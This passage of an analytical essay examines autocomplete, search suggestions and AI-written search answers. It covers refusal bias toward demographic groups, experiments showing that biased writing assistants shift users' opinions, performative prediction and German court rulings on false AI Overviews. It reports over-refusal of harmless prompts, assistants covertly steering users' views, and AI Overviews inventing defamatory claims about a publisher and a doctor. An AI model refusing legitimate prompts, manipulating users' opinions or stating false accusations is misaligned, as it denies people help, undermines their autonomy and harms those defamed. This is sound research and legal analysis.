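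Safeguards against prejudice also blocked some harmless prompts about the groups they were meant to protect. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jews and 12% of those that mentioned Latinos. Its predecessor, Llama-3-8B, refused to respond to a user who wrote that they loved their people and were proud to be Jewish.

Disabled people received too little protection from unsafe replies. Airavata gave unsafe replies to 9% of hostile prompts about mental disability, the highest rate for any group in any model tested. DeepSeek chose one of two lists of insults for the mentally ill when a prompt asked it to pick between them.

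In the better models, the differences in unsafe replies were tiny, such as 0.20% for women and 0.04% for Muslims in Llama-3.1-8B. The choice of test could matter more than the group. DeepSeek's rate of unsafe replies was almost 30% on one set of harmful prompts, but below 1% on another for every group named. The two judging models agreed much more closely on which replies were refusals than on which were unsafe.

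Larger commercial models have shown similar patterns. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports how often GPT-4o, Llama-70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro refused harmful requests about different groups. Among religious groups, the models most often refused requests about Jews and Muslims and least often refused those about Taoists, with atheists and Christians also near the bottom. Among nationalities, requests about Americans, Canadians and the French had some of the lowest refusal rates, while requests about Mexicans had some of the highest. The models complied most often with requests about men or women.

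The result for men and women resembles the gap that Leidinger and Rogers found in Google's suggestions, but the result for nationalities does not. Google protected Americans and British people well, whereas the chat models refused more often for people from several poorer countries. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* that refusals in four recent Chinese chat models also depended on which group the prompt named. None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026, so they can't show how unevenly those models protect different groups.

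Whether a model refuses can depend on the kind of request as well as the group. *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* (2025) reports that every model tested sometimes refused to describe an individual from a given group, often with an apology that it could not generalise from gender or sexual orientation. But GPT never refused to rate how society views the group. The difference is reasonable, because a model can report a prejudice in a rating without endorsing it, whereas to describe an invented person it has to either use the stereotype or leave it out.

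## Experiments on how suggestions change opinions and writing

Suggestions may change what people search for, write or believe, even if the company only wants to guess their next words. Audits don't measure such effects because they only record what a system displays. Researchers test for them by giving people different suggestions at random and comparing what they do afterwards.

In most of these experiments the researchers made the suggestions one-sided on purpose. The results still matter for a company that only means to predict, because users see the words and not the intention behind them. But everyday suggestions are usually less one-sided, so the experiments show how large the effect can be rather than its usual size.

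### Search suggestions and undecided voters

In June 2016 a video by the American news channel SourceFed claimed that Google showed fewer negative suggestions about Hillary Clinton than its competitors did. That August, Google completed "hillary clinton is" only with "winning" and "awesome", while all ten of Yahoo's suggestions were negative. The psychologist Robert Epstein and four colleagues ran five experiments to measure how such a difference could affect voters. Epstein presented the full study to a US Senate subcommittee in *America's Digital Shield* (2023), and the journal version followed a year later (dblp, *Computers in Human Behavior, Volume 160*, 2024).

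The first four experiments tested which suggestions people choose. In one, 609 Americans saw lists for Tim Kaine and Mike Pence, the candidates for vice president. Each list had four suggestions and a space for typing something else. Each man had two lists, one containing "scandal" and the other containing "office" in the same position. "Scandal" received 41.6% of the clicks, and participants chose it 5.8 times as often as "office". Undecided voters chose it 14.8 times as often.

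Participants' politics also affected what they clicked. Liberals clicked "scandal" 53.7% of the time for Pence, the conservative, but only 22.4% of the time for Kaine. In a second experiment with 1,126 people, participants clicked "scandal" nearly half of the time when it was at the top of the list and less often when it was further down.

Epstein also concluded that a list of four suggestions gives a company the most control over what people search for, but the data don't support this. Participants clicked the negative suggestion 51% of the time in lists of two, 39% in lists of four and 23% in lists of eight. The claim sounds incriminating because Google showed four suggestions on computers from 2010 to 2017.

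The fifth experiment measured votes. The researchers recruited 340 Americans who knew little about Tony Abbott and Julia Gillard, the main candidates in Australia's 2010 election. Participants read a short paragraph about each, said whom they would vote for, and then used an imitation of Google for up to 15 minutes. Three of the four groups first had to click one of four suggestions about a candidate. A positive suggestion led to results that put pages favouring that candidate first, and a negative one led to the same pages in reverse order. The fourth group saw no suggestions and went straight to results that favoured one candidate.

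| Suggestions shown | Participants | Change in votes for the candidate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83 | +39.6% |
| Four positive | 91 | +48.9% |
| Three positive, one negative | 84 | −7.5% (could be chance) |
| Four negative | 82 | −40.5% |

In the mixed list, the single negative suggestion took 45.2% of the clicks and roughly cancelled out the three positive ones.

### What the clicks led to

People who saw no suggestions shifted almost as much as those who saw four positive ones. Both groups read the results in the same order, so the results alone could have produced most of the change. The mixed list fits this explanation. If 54.8% of people shift by +48.9% and 45.2% shift by −40.5%, the average is about +8%. In a group of 84, that is hard to tell apart from the −7.5% Epstein found.

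The experiment therefore supports the narrower claim that a suggestion can change an opinion by sending someone to different pages. Other research supports the idea that seeing different pages can change an opinion. Leung and colleagues ran 21 studies with 9,906 participants, according to Biz New Orleans' *Tulane Study Reveals Online Searches Reinforce Bias*. Scientific American reported that people who saw results for "nuclear energy is good" felt better about nuclear energy than those who saw results for "nuclear energy is bad". People who saw results about caffeine's health benefits were also more likely to choose a caffeinated drink than those who saw results about its risks.

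Epstein did not test whether an accusation changes the opinion of someone who sees it but doesn't click on anything. The Milan judges in A.B.'s case were worried about this effect, and it is the main danger for Jan Muster. To test for it, researchers would need a group that reads the suggestions but never sees any results.

The imitation search engine also differed from a real one in ways that probably made the effect larger. Participants had to click a suggestion, whereas people do so in about 23% of real searches, according to an estimate Epstein cites. They also had time to study the list, whereas Epstein acknowledges that real suggestions often appear for only a fraction of a second. Finally, the researchers made every negative suggestion lead to pages against the candidate. On a real search engine, a query such as "kaine scandal" might bring up articles explaining that there was no scandal.

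Participants knew almost nothing about the candidates, and Epstein notes that such voters are easier to sway. The Daily Beast's *Could Google Rig the 2016 Election* similarly criticized an earlier study of search rankings by Epstein and Ronald Robertson as an artificial simulation in which participants gave their opinions, searched when told to, and then gave their opinions again.

Epstein's best-known claim is that suppressing negative suggestions for one candidate can turn an even split among undecided voters into more than 90 to 10. The calculation adds the shifts of two groups, 39.6% and 48.9%, to get a lead of 88.5 points, but nobody was in both groups. If 50 out of 100 voters support a candidate and that number rises by 48.9%, the candidate has about 74 votes. A lead of 74 to 26 is still enormous, but none of the four groups' results support a larger one.

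The percentages are easy to misread. Zweig's *Watching the watchers* examines the measure behind them, "vote manipulation power", as Epstein and Robertson used it in 2015. In their first experiment, one candidate gained 14 votes in a group of 34 and the other gained one vote in another group of 34. The measure divides these 15 votes by the 31 people who had supported the favoured candidates from the start, which gives 48%, but 15 votes are only 22% of the 68 participants. When Epstein and Robertson tested about 2,150 voters during a real election in India, the measure came to 10.6%, while Zweig puts the actual shift at 2% to 4% of voters.

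Epstein estimates that biased suggestions and results together might have moved between 1.48 million and 2 million votes to Clinton in 2016. The estimate assumes that Google favoured Clinton for months and that the laboratory effect carries over to real voters. The experiments tested neither assumption. The later *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)* (Epstein, Newland and Tang, 2025) argues that repeated exposure makes such shifts larger, but it comes from the same group. Google dismissed Epstein's work on search results as that of a misguided amateur, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This psychologist claims Google search results unfairly steer voters to the left* (2019).

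### Writing assistants that lean to one side

Search suggestions are short, and most of their effect seems to come from the pages they lead to. A writing assistant suggests whole sentences, including arguments, which the user reads while deciding what to say.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A control group of 507 wrote without help. The others were split into two groups and used an assistant based on GPT-3, which suggested a continuation about a second and a half after they stopped typing. Hidden instructions made one group's assistant argue that social media is good and the other group's argue that it is bad. Both of these groups could accept a suggestion word by word, ask for a new one or keep typing.

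A separate group of 500 people then judged the posts sentence by sentence. Participants with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and those with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad.

Convenience explains some of the shift towards the assistant's view. Participants were paid for a short task, and the fastest writers shifted most. But even those who took four to six minutes wrote noticeably more one-sided posts than the control group. On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely themselves and took only 11.5% entirely from the assistant.

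Participants' opinions changed less than their writing. In a survey afterwards, 45% of people who had used the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. This is a small effect by the usual standards of psychology. Jakesch and colleagues did not ask for opinions before the task, because people who have just stated a view tend to stick to it. They relied on random assignment to make the groups comparable.

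Few participants noticed that the assistant's suggestions favored one side. Only 10% of those who already agreed with that side found the suggestions unbalanced. Among those who disagreed, 30% found them unbalanced, but more than half called them balanced and reasonable.

### The 2026 experiments, and warnings that did not help

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues tested the effect again on other topics and published the results in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments with 2,582 participants in total.

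In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. Some wrote alone, and others used an assistant whose suggestions favoured the tests. A third group read a list of the assistant's arguments, then wrote without the assistant. People who used the assistant ended up almost half a point more favourable to the tests, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote alone. The list had a weaker effect, so new information alone doesn't explain the result.

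In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before they wrote, a step missing from the 2023 study. The topics were the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The opinions of participants with an assistant shifted towards its position, while those of the control group did not change.

The researchers also tried to protect people by telling some participants about the bias before the task and others straight afterwards, but neither group's views shifted any less. Mor Naaman, a member of the team, told Scientific American that "nothing helped". This is a problem for companies that rely on disclaimers, since the team's warning resembled the notices that chatbots already carry about possible mistakes, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Williams-Ceci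 wondered whether a warning beside each suggestion might work better.

About 30% of the assistant's users in the first experiment accepted none of its words, and the shift appeared among them too. This comparison is weaker than the main one, because people who reject every suggestion may differ from the control group in other ways. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 1,291 writing sessions to examine whether people who reject a suggested sentence may still adopt its idea. A topic was more likely to appear in the finished essay if the assistant had suggested it, even after the researchers accounted for text that the writer had accepted directly.

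They also interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions to them. Suggestions often arrived before these writers had worked out what they thought, so they began by judging the assistant's idea and then built on it. The writers felt fully in control because they could have changed any word.

It is unclear why opinions shift. People may adjust their views to match what they have written, or infer their views from it. The assistant's arguments may also come to mind more easily afterwards. The experiments measured opinions only shortly after the task, so the effect may fade within days. They also did not measure voting. Naaman told Science News that swaying 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could decide an election, but the effects of assistants with opposite leanings would partly cancel out.

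The 2026 experiments repeated the 2023 result with new topics and newer models, but they are not an independent replication because Jakesch, Bhat, Naaman and Lior Zalmanson worked on both studies. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* found that people also defer to AI on a different task. Participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their own answer 32.7% of the time when the AI disagreed and 0.3% of the time when it agreed. But the researchers had told them that the AI was trained for the task, which gave them reason to treat its answer as advice, whereas the writing assistants influenced people without being presented as more knowledgeable.

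### "Do you want to meet him?"

When Google developed Smart Compose, which offers to finish sentences in Gmail, it had to decide how much the system should guess. *Gmail Smart Compose* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2019) describes the large language model that generates the suggestions. According to KPBS (2018), a research scientist at Google typed "I am meeting an investor next week" in January 2018, and the system suggested "Do you want to meet him?", although the email hadn't mentioned the investor's sex.

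The team tried several ways of correcting the assumption, but none worked reliably, so Google blocked gendered pronouns from the suggestions. Global News reported that a user who typed "I love" might see "you" or "it", but never "him" or "her". The public learned of the rule in November 2018, but Google said it had applied since the feature launched in May, according to WashU's *Google got rid of Smart Compose pronouns because humans are sexist*.

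"Him" may well have been the best prediction. In an invented example, people write 1,000 emails about an investor, who is a man in 800 of them and a woman in 200. A system that always suggests "him" is right 80% of the time. If writers overlook one wrong suggestion in ten, 20 emails will call a woman "him". More training data would only confirm that most investors are men, without showing whether the investor in a particular email is a man or a woman.

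A wrong search suggestion usually wastes only a glance, but a wrong word in an email goes to somebody else under the user's name. The investor who reads it can't see that software proposed the word, so she will blame the writer. A correct guess saves three keystrokes. Little was lost by the block, which affected less than 1% of Smart Compose's suggestions, according to Government Technology's *Question of the Day for 11/28/2018* (2018).

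A writer who accepts a suggestion is willing to send the words, but might not have chosen them without the suggestion. The people Bhat and colleagues interviewed felt in control even while they developed ideas that the assistant had supplied. Google could still argue that it only predicts the words and that users endorse them by accepting them. That argument is stronger for writing suggestions than for search, because only the writer sees a rejected suggestion.

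### How suggestions change the query log

The "snowball effect" that French judges described can also widen the gap between two ordinary queries. Suppose 100 people type the same prefix, and 55 want query A while 45 want query B. The engine ranks by frequency, so A comes first. If a tenth of the people who wanted B choose A because it is at the top, 4.5 searches move from B to A. The log then records 59.5 searches for A and 40.5 for B, so the gap grows from 10 to 19.

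If the next 100 people have the same wishes, the log will again record 59.5 and 40.5. The gap stays at 19, but nobody can tell from the log that it was originally 10. The gap keeps growing if the list also changes what people want. If each new group wants A and B in the proportions last recorded in the log, the figures become about 63.6 and 36.4, then 67.2 and 32.8.

The starting order can even decide the winner. Suppose that a news story has briefly put B on top, while 55 of 100 people still want A. A tenth of those 55 take B because it is listed first, so the log records 49.5 choices for A and 50.5 for B. The engine keeps B in first place, which seems justified because B leads in the log.

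Epstein's click experiments suggest that if a system learns from clicks, suggestions that make accusations would gain the most. The system would move "scandal" above "office" even if few people had been looking for a scandal.

Writing assistants can produce a slower version of the same feedback loop, because people publish text they wrote with an assistant and developers may train later models on it. Bhat and colleagues warn that this could entrench a model's biases.

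### Predictions that change what they predict

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. This influence can be welcome, as in an example from *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), where doctors learn from a forecast that a patient may develop an illness and use this to prevent it.

In the usual theory of machine learning, the data stay the same whichever model a company uses. Perdomo and colleagues let them depend on the model. If θ stands for the model's settings, D(θ) is the distribution of data that arises once people are using that model. A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best predictor of the data that its own use produces. In symbols, the stable settings θ_PS satisfy

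θ_PS = argmin over θ of E_{z ~ D(θ_PS)} [ ℓ(z; θ) ]

Here z is one observation, such as a search, and ℓ(z; θ) is the penalty for predicting it badly. E is the average over the data, and argmin gives the settings with the lowest average penalty. If the company retrains a stable model on the new data, it gets the same model back.

The search example has two stable points. The best forecast of A's share is 59.5% when A is on top and 49.5% when B is on top, so each forecast keeps the current order in place. Each forecast matches the company's log, but neither equals the 55% who wanted A.

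Stability is different from having the lowest possible error. To compare models fairly, one has to judge each on the data that it would itself produce. This average is the *performative risk*:

PR(θ) = E_{z ~ D(θ)} [ ℓ(z; θ) ]

A model with the lowest performative risk is called *performatively optimal*. A common penalty for a forecast of A's share is the squared difference between the forecast and each person's choice, counted as 1 for A and 0 for B. The average penalty is about 0.241 (0.595 × 0.405) with A on top and about 0.250 (0.495 × 0.505) with B on top. Putting A first lowers the penalty because it makes people's choices more alike. If the list persuaded everyone to choose A, the penalty would fall to zero.

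Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, distinguish *learning*, in which a company reduces its prediction errors by finding out more about what people will do, from *steering*, in which it reduces them by moving people towards what it has predicted. Both raise a score that counts how often users enter the suggested query, so a team that only wants better predictions can end up influencing people without deciding to.

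Retraining may not correct this. Perdomo and colleagues worked out the conditions under which repeated retraining reaches a stable point with nearly the lowest error, but *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which methods for finding stable points reach the highest performative risk. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of continuously updating systems will become stable even if no one aims for stability, as long as they do about as well over time as the best fixed model would have done on the same data.

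A predictor with a good record may still be influencing the outcomes it predicts. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to build predictors that shape the data and still make forecasts that efficient tests can't distinguish from the true outcomes.

A search company can measure its influence by randomizing the order of its suggestions. If half of the people in the example see A first and half see B first, the log records an average of 54.5 searches for A and 45.5 for B, which is close to what they wanted.

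## The Munich ruling of 2026: from suggesting "scam" to answering "yes"

Epstein's experiments suggest that a search suggestion changes opinions mainly through the pages it leads to. Google now shows *AI Overviews*, AI-written summaries above the search results, so a suggestion can lead straight to an answer. When people typed the name of Verlagshaus24, a German publisher's online shop, Google's autocomplete offered the word "Betrugsmasche" (scam). In January 2026, the suggested search brought up an AI Overview that began with "Yes" and accused the publisher of cheating its customers.

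On 28 May 2026 the Munich district court (LG München I) ordered Google to stop making most of these accusations. The judges treated the overview as Google's own statement and Google as a direct infringer. They refused to apply the 2013 autocomplete ruling (VI ZR 269/12), under which a search engine has no duty to check until it receives a complaint. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (2026) describes the falsehood as ordinary but the theory of liability as unusual.

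### From the first search to the injunction

The claimants were a publishing house, which has 12 brands and runs the shop Verlagshaus24, and a subsidiary that mainly publishes books and magazines about technology and history. On 20 January 2026, a search for the shop's name and "Betrugsmasche" produced an overview that described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. According to this text, the publisher lured customers into subscription traps, demanded money from people who had already paid, and often changed its name and web address to make itself harder to identify. A search on 26 January produced a similar overview that began with "Yes" and added that the publisher billed people for things like company listings after phone calls that had never taken place.

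Both overviews cited a law firm's warning that was about a different business and mentioned neither publisher. The publishers submitted an affidavit that they had no connection with the companies in the overviews. The affidavit came from the German association of publishers and booksellers, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*.

The judges did not examine how the mistake arose, but the way the software works suggests an explanation. Four days later, in a case about perfume, the Berlin district court explained that the AI takes web pages the search engine rates as relevant and produces a sequence of words likely to fit the query (LG Berlin II, 2026). For the query "verlagshaus24 betrugsmasche", a warning about someone else's scam fits the word "betrugsmasche". If the model then attaches that warning to verlagshaus24, it writes a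 fluent answer about the wrong company.

On 2 February the publishers' lawyers complained to Google by letter and email. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that email address, and referred the lawyers to an online form, which they then used. On 10 February the search still produced similar text. Two weeks later Google asked for more information. By the time of the court case the overviews had improved, and included a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company that came up in similar contexts.

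The court heard the case on 23 April. Under its injunction, Google can be fined up to €250,000 for each violation, even while the ruling can still be appealed. Connor (2026) reported in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* on 12 June that Google said it would appeal. No decision on an appeal appears to be public yet.

A Google spokesperson told reporters that the vast majority of AI Overviews are accurate. That may be true overall, but a search that pairs a company's name with "scam" is harder than most to answer accurately, because it also matches pages about other companies' scams.

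### Why the judges called it Google's own statement

Google argued that it was at most an indirect infringer, because its search engine only displayed information from other people's websites. Under the BGH's case law, a search engine that merely helps people find content is not a direct infringer. It becomes one if it adopts the content as its own, which depends on whether a reasonable average user would think the search engine has taken responsibility for the content.

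The judges began with the language of the overviews, which included the answer "Yes", whereas search results consist of links and short extracts. The overviews also had a structure that came from none of the linked pages, with a summary first, then a list of the alleged scam's features, and finally advice for customers.

The judges gave more weight to the fact that some of the accusations were not in any of the linked pages. No page connected the publishers with the other companies or claimed that they kept switching between those names. This is the most convincing part of the reasoning, because it means Google cannot argue that others made these accusations first. In 2013, Google could at least point to users who had typed R.S.'s name and "fraud" together, but nobody appears to have connected the publishers with these companies before Google's AI did.

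The judges also reasoned that Google had to answer for the results because it had introduced the AI and only Google could influence the AI's algorithms. This is correct, but it doesn't explain why an overview should be treated more strictly than a suggestion, since Google controls its autocomplete software just as fully.

A better reason for the difference is that Google can check an overview more easily. It couldn't find out whether R.S. was a fraudster without investigating him, but it can compare an overview with the pages it is based on. That comparison can catch claims the AI has invented, though not false claims in the pages themselves. In this case, it would have shown that the law firm was warning about somebody else.

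Google had also relied on the BGH's view that the law should not make search engines unworkable. The judges replied that people need search results to cope with the amount of data on the internet, but don't need a summary as well. At the hearing, Google argued that liability would make it impossible to use AI in search, but it offered no evidence. The judges' point about what people need distinguishes AI summaries from the search results in the BGH's 2018 ruling better than from autocomplete. People can search without autocomplete too, and the BGH still protected it from a general duty to check.

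Finally, the judges considered what would happen if Google had to act only on obvious violations, as it does with search results. The publishers could not sue the websites, because the websites had not made the accusations. Google would not have to act either if it took a thorough check to show that the accusations were false, so the publishers would have nobody to hold responsible. PPC Land calls this the judgment's most consequential passage.

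The argument is strong against the rule for search results but weaker against the autocomplete rule, although the Munich judges thought it applied to both. The wording of the 2013 ruling does not limit Google's duty to obvious violations, so someone who complains about a false suggestion still has a remedy.

### An answer, "not a question"

The judges mentioned the suggestion "Betrugsmasche" only in passing, and the publishers had not asked them to ban it. The suggestion helped to show that the overviews had appeared and to answer Google's objection that the publishers had not specified which searches they meant.

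In paragraph 42 of the judgment, the judges explained why the overview went well beyond a suggestion. The dispute was about a statement that the AI had generated by weighing and evaluating the search results, not about the query, the suggested word or the individual results. That statement gave users an answer of its own, not a question ("nicht Frage").

This remark is close to the view of the Italian judge in Pinerolo, who compared a string of words in a search box to a question. The BGH had gone further in 2013 and held that a suggestion states a factual connection. The Munich judges did not reject that view, and they did not need to interpret the suggestion. They still identified an important difference, since a user has to interpret the suggestion verlagshaus24 [betrugsmasche] but not the answer "Yes".

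A query log can justify the suggestion jan muster [fraud], but an overview that begins with "Yes" needs evidence about Muster himself. If one such rumour in ten is true, a system that answered "Yes" to every search of this kind would be wrong nine times out of ten, even if autocomplete had predicted every search correctly.

Someone who only wanted to buy a railway magazine could type the shop's name, see "scam" suggested and select it out of curiosity. Google would then have both suggested the search and answered it. The judges did not treat this as making matters worse, presumably because the overview was unlawful whoever had thought of the search. But if the suggestion leads people to run a search they had not planned, more people see the false overview, including some who had never doubted the publisher.

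### Whether users know that AI makes mistakes

Google argued that reasonable users can see from the links that an overview is based on other people's pages, so they don't think Google takes responsibility for it. It added that these users can check the links and know they have to, because nobody should trust AI-generated information blindly.

The judges accepted that users can check an AI Overview, but under German law a speaker is generally still liable for a false statement that readers could disprove with further research. The courts had already developed this rule for newspapers. Some people read only the front-page headlines, so a headline that makes sense by itself has to be accurate by itself, even if the article inside corrects it. Courts apply the same rule to short previews on websites and in apps. The judges considered an AI Overview just as self-contained, and saw nothing in its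 text that warned of errors or gave users a reason to check.

The judges also pointed out that Google's argument undermines its own account of why overviews are useful. Overviews would save little time if everyone knew they were unreliable and had to open every link.

That reply is good but incomplete. A summary can be useful even if people should check some of its claims. Someone might reasonably trust an overview about boiling eggs but look for proof before believing that a company cheats its customers. But the overview presents both in the same confident tone and leaves users to decide which claims need checking.

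Some evidence indicates that people look at the sources less often when they see an overview. PPC Land cites research on 300,000 search terms, which found that clicks on top-ranking pages fall by 34.5% when an AI Overview appears. The drop doesn't show that users believed the overview, since some may have lost interest. But Google's argument depends on people opening the links, and the figure suggests that many don't.

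The ruling leaves open whether a clear warning would have helped Google. Each overview had a small menu symbol that opened further information about the source, but few people are likely to look there before reading a one-word answer. The judges relied partly on the lack of a warning in the text, so a warning beside the accusation might change a court's view of how users understand it. A general notice that AI can make mistakes would be less persuasive, because it doesn't identify which statement is wrong. Warnings also failed to protect people in the experiments of Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, although those tested biased arguments rather than false accusations.

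### Which accusations Google could have defended

The parent company asked the court to ban ten statements, and the court banned eight. Under the ruling, Google's responsibility extends beyond claims that its AI invents.

Google submitted customer reviews and forum posts to show that the overviews had some basis. Customers had complained about unjustified payment reminders, poor customer service and subscriptions they had paid for but not received. The judges found nothing in the reviews about subscription traps. They accepted that some other accusations, such as the claim that the publisher did not unlock digital content after payment, might have come from reviews.

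Google also lost on those. Because these statements of fact could seriously damage the publishers' reputation, Google had to show they were true. Reviews by unknown people on websites that don't check them were not enough to do so. Google had turned the complaints into statements in its own words, so it could not claim to be only passing them on.

An overview reporting that "several reviewers say they could not open content they had paid for" would have been easier to defend than one stating as fact that the publisher does not unlock paid content. It would have reported only what others wrote, which Google can verify by reading the reviews. Attribution still might not have been enough in every case, because the injunction covers spreading the accusations as well as making them.

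The judges classified the opening claim, that the publisher was known for dubious practices, as an opinion because it mixed facts with a value judgement. German law protects even harsh or poorly argued opinions, but this one had much weaker protection because it rested mainly on the false connection with the other companies.

The judges also found Google's free-speech argument weak because an algorithm had produced the opinion, so it did not express a conviction held by anyone at Google, and because offering AI search is mainly a business activity. In the French case about "escroc", Google escaped liability for insult because nobody had intended the words, but in Munich the same fact counted against it. The judges thus held Google responsible for a statement as its own without finding that anyone at Google believed it.

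The court rejected two requests from the publishers. One was to stop Google from claiming that they worked with a debt collection company. The judges did not think this claim was damaging enough to make Google prove it, and the publishers had not shown that it was false. The other was to ban the claim that they sold subscriptions and collected debts in dubious ways, which neither overview stated. Readers might have inferred this, but a court can ban an implied claim only if it is factual and readers are practically forced to infer it.

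That rule could matter for autocomplete. The word "fraud" beside a name rarely forces readers to conclude that the person committed it. The BGH avoided this problem in 2013 by interpreting the suggestion to mean only that the person had some connection with fraud. An AI Overview makes the accusation explicitly, so a court doesn't have to infer it from one word.

### Answers that change with every search

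Google also argued that an injunction was unnecessary because machine learning had changed the text and the old version no longer appeared. The judges rejected this argument because Google had not signed a binding promise to pay a penalty if the accusations returned and, by its own account, could not rule out that they would.

Google's AI writes a new overview for each search, so a few clean results are weak evidence that a false accusation never appears. If the accusation appeared in 5% of searches, someone who repeated the search 20 times would have a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of never seeing it. At 1,000 searches a month, about 50 would still show it.

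This variation also makes it harder for the people named to prove what happened. The publishers relied on emails with copies of the overviews attached and a printout of a results page. In *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026), a German lawyer advises people to save a screenshot with the search terms, date and time, because the same answer may never appear again.

### Whether a complaint is still necessary

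Since an injunction against a direct infringer doesn't depend on fault, the publishers did not, strictly speaking, need to complain to Google first. But the judges raised the possibility of requiring Google to check an overview only after someone reports a possible violation. They did not have to decide this question, because the publishers had complained twice and Google had still not compared the text with its sources. The publishers asked only for an injunction, so the court also did not decide whether Google owes compensation for harm done before a complaint.

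A second German case left the same question open. On 24 September 2026 the Aachen district court ruled on AI Mode, Google's search chatbot. According to Pfitzer, a doctor who had been a professor at a university hospital until June learned in August how AI Mode responded to searches for his name and "Freistellung" (release from duties). It answered that he had been suspended, convicted of a crime and involved in several employment lawsuits, all of which concerned another former professor.

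The doctor wrote to Google the same day, and Google said it would take no action. A lawyer's letter in September did not help either. The judges then banned three versions of the text in an interim order. They followed the Munich court in holding Google responsible for new statements that its AI produces from other people's pages. But they also relied on Google's knowledge of the mistake and its refusal to correct it.

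The Aachen judges thought Google could easily have checked the statements. They wrote that if Google had given its own AI the doctor's objections, the AI would have concluded that the statements were false. That may be true here, but the test is risky because a chat model may accept an objection just because it sounds confident. A convicted fraudster could use the same method to remove an accurate answer. Comparing the text with its sources is safer, provided somebody checks that the sources are about the right person.

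### Berlin: a new format for search results

On 1 June 2026, four days after the Munich ruling, the Berlin district court rejected a request for an injunction over AI Overviews and AI Mode. The applicant, part of a perfume and cosmetics group, argued that Google was infringing its trade marks. When users asked Google for "Duftzwillinge" (scent twins) of the applicant's branded perfumes, the AI listed cheaper imitations and linked to their sellers.

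Under EU trade mark law, it had to show that Google itself used the marks. Use requires active conduct and control, and the mark must be part of the company's own commercial communication. Creating the technical conditions for others to use a mark is not enough, even if the company earns money from it. The EU's highest court had applied this rule to Google in 2010, in a case about advertisers who chose other companies' trade marks as search terms for their advertisements.

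The Berlin judges found that Google did not use the marks. In their view, a reasonably attentive user understands that the AI summarises search results and doesn't expect Google to create its own content, so an overview is merely a new format for search results. They also found that Google does not steer the content, which depends on what other people have published and how well it matches the query. Nothing suggested that the AI favoured Google's advertising customers, although Google sometimes showed advertisements for the imitations above the overview.

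The applicant also relied on unfair competition law. That claim failed because Google does not sell perfume and received no payment for the links in the AI's answers.

### How far the facts explain the difference

Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) presents the two rulings as part of an emerging debate. Another German law firm, SKW Schwarz, finds the same principle in both: a provider loses the special protection of search engines and hosts if users understand the AI's output as the provider's own statement.

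The outcomes differed because the facts were different. The Munich overviews contained damaging falsehoods that appeared in none of the sources. In Berlin, the AI summarised pages that actually compared the perfumes, and it gave users the list they had asked for. The applicant objected that the answer helped its competitors, whether or not it was accurate. The applicant also made clear that it was not accusing Google of ignoring a complaint, whereas the Munich publishers had complained twice.

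The legal tests also differed. A statement can be defamatory without being part of anyone's commercial communication, so Google could be responsible for the words of an overview without "using", in the legal sense, the trade marks that appear in it.

A Frankfurt ruling from September 2025 also depended on whether the text was false. heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI* reports that the district court accepted that false AI texts can count as obstructing competition, which would allow companies to sue under antitrust law. But the claimant, a surgeon, lost because the overview was not false, according to PPC Land.

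The facts do not fully explain why the two courts disagreed. The Berlin judges added that users would see the text as a summary of other people's content even if it did not refer to its sources. The Munich judges thought that users would take a very similar text as Google's own answer. Neither court appears to have relied on a survey, so their disagreement is like the one between the Cologne judges and the BGH over autocomplete.

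The judges also disagreed about control. Those in Munich looked at who designs and runs the AI, while those in Berlin looked at where the information comes from. Both matter, but the Berlin judges went too far when they wrote that the result depends exclusively on what others have published. The overviews in the Munich case connected the publishers with certain companies, and no linked page had made that connection, so the AI must have contributed something.

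The Berlin judges contrasted Google's AI with a website's internal search engine from an earlier case. That engine had chosen its results by automatically evaluating customers' behaviour, which the judges regarded as a sign of control. Google chooses its search suggestions in much the same way, so by this standard it would, oddly, have more control over the suggestion "scam" than over the answer "Yes".

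A higher court could uphold both outcomes, because one case was about false accusations and the other about trade marks. But it would have to decide whether users see an AI Overview as Google's answer or as a summary of what others have written.

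## What the cases share, and what they teach about aligning language models

The courts in Munich and Berlin disagreed about whether an AI-written answer is Google's own statement. Developers of chat models face a similar question earlier, when they turn a model that only continues text into an assistant a company can offer to the public. Search companies have been altering predictors for much longer, and their cases show what they changed and the drawbacks of those changes.

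| Case | Form of the text | Who composed it | Objection | Remedy | Cost of the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R.S., Germany, 2013 | Name and one word | Earlier users | False link to fraud and Scientology | Removal after a complaint | Google may delete true accusations to avoid a dispute |
| French record companies, 2012 | Song or artist and one word | Earlier users | Led people to pirated music | Removal of the word | Legal uses of the services become harder to find |
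| Janice Duffy, Australia, 2015 | Name and a phrase | Earlier users | False accusation | Damages | People may use the rule to silence fair criticism |
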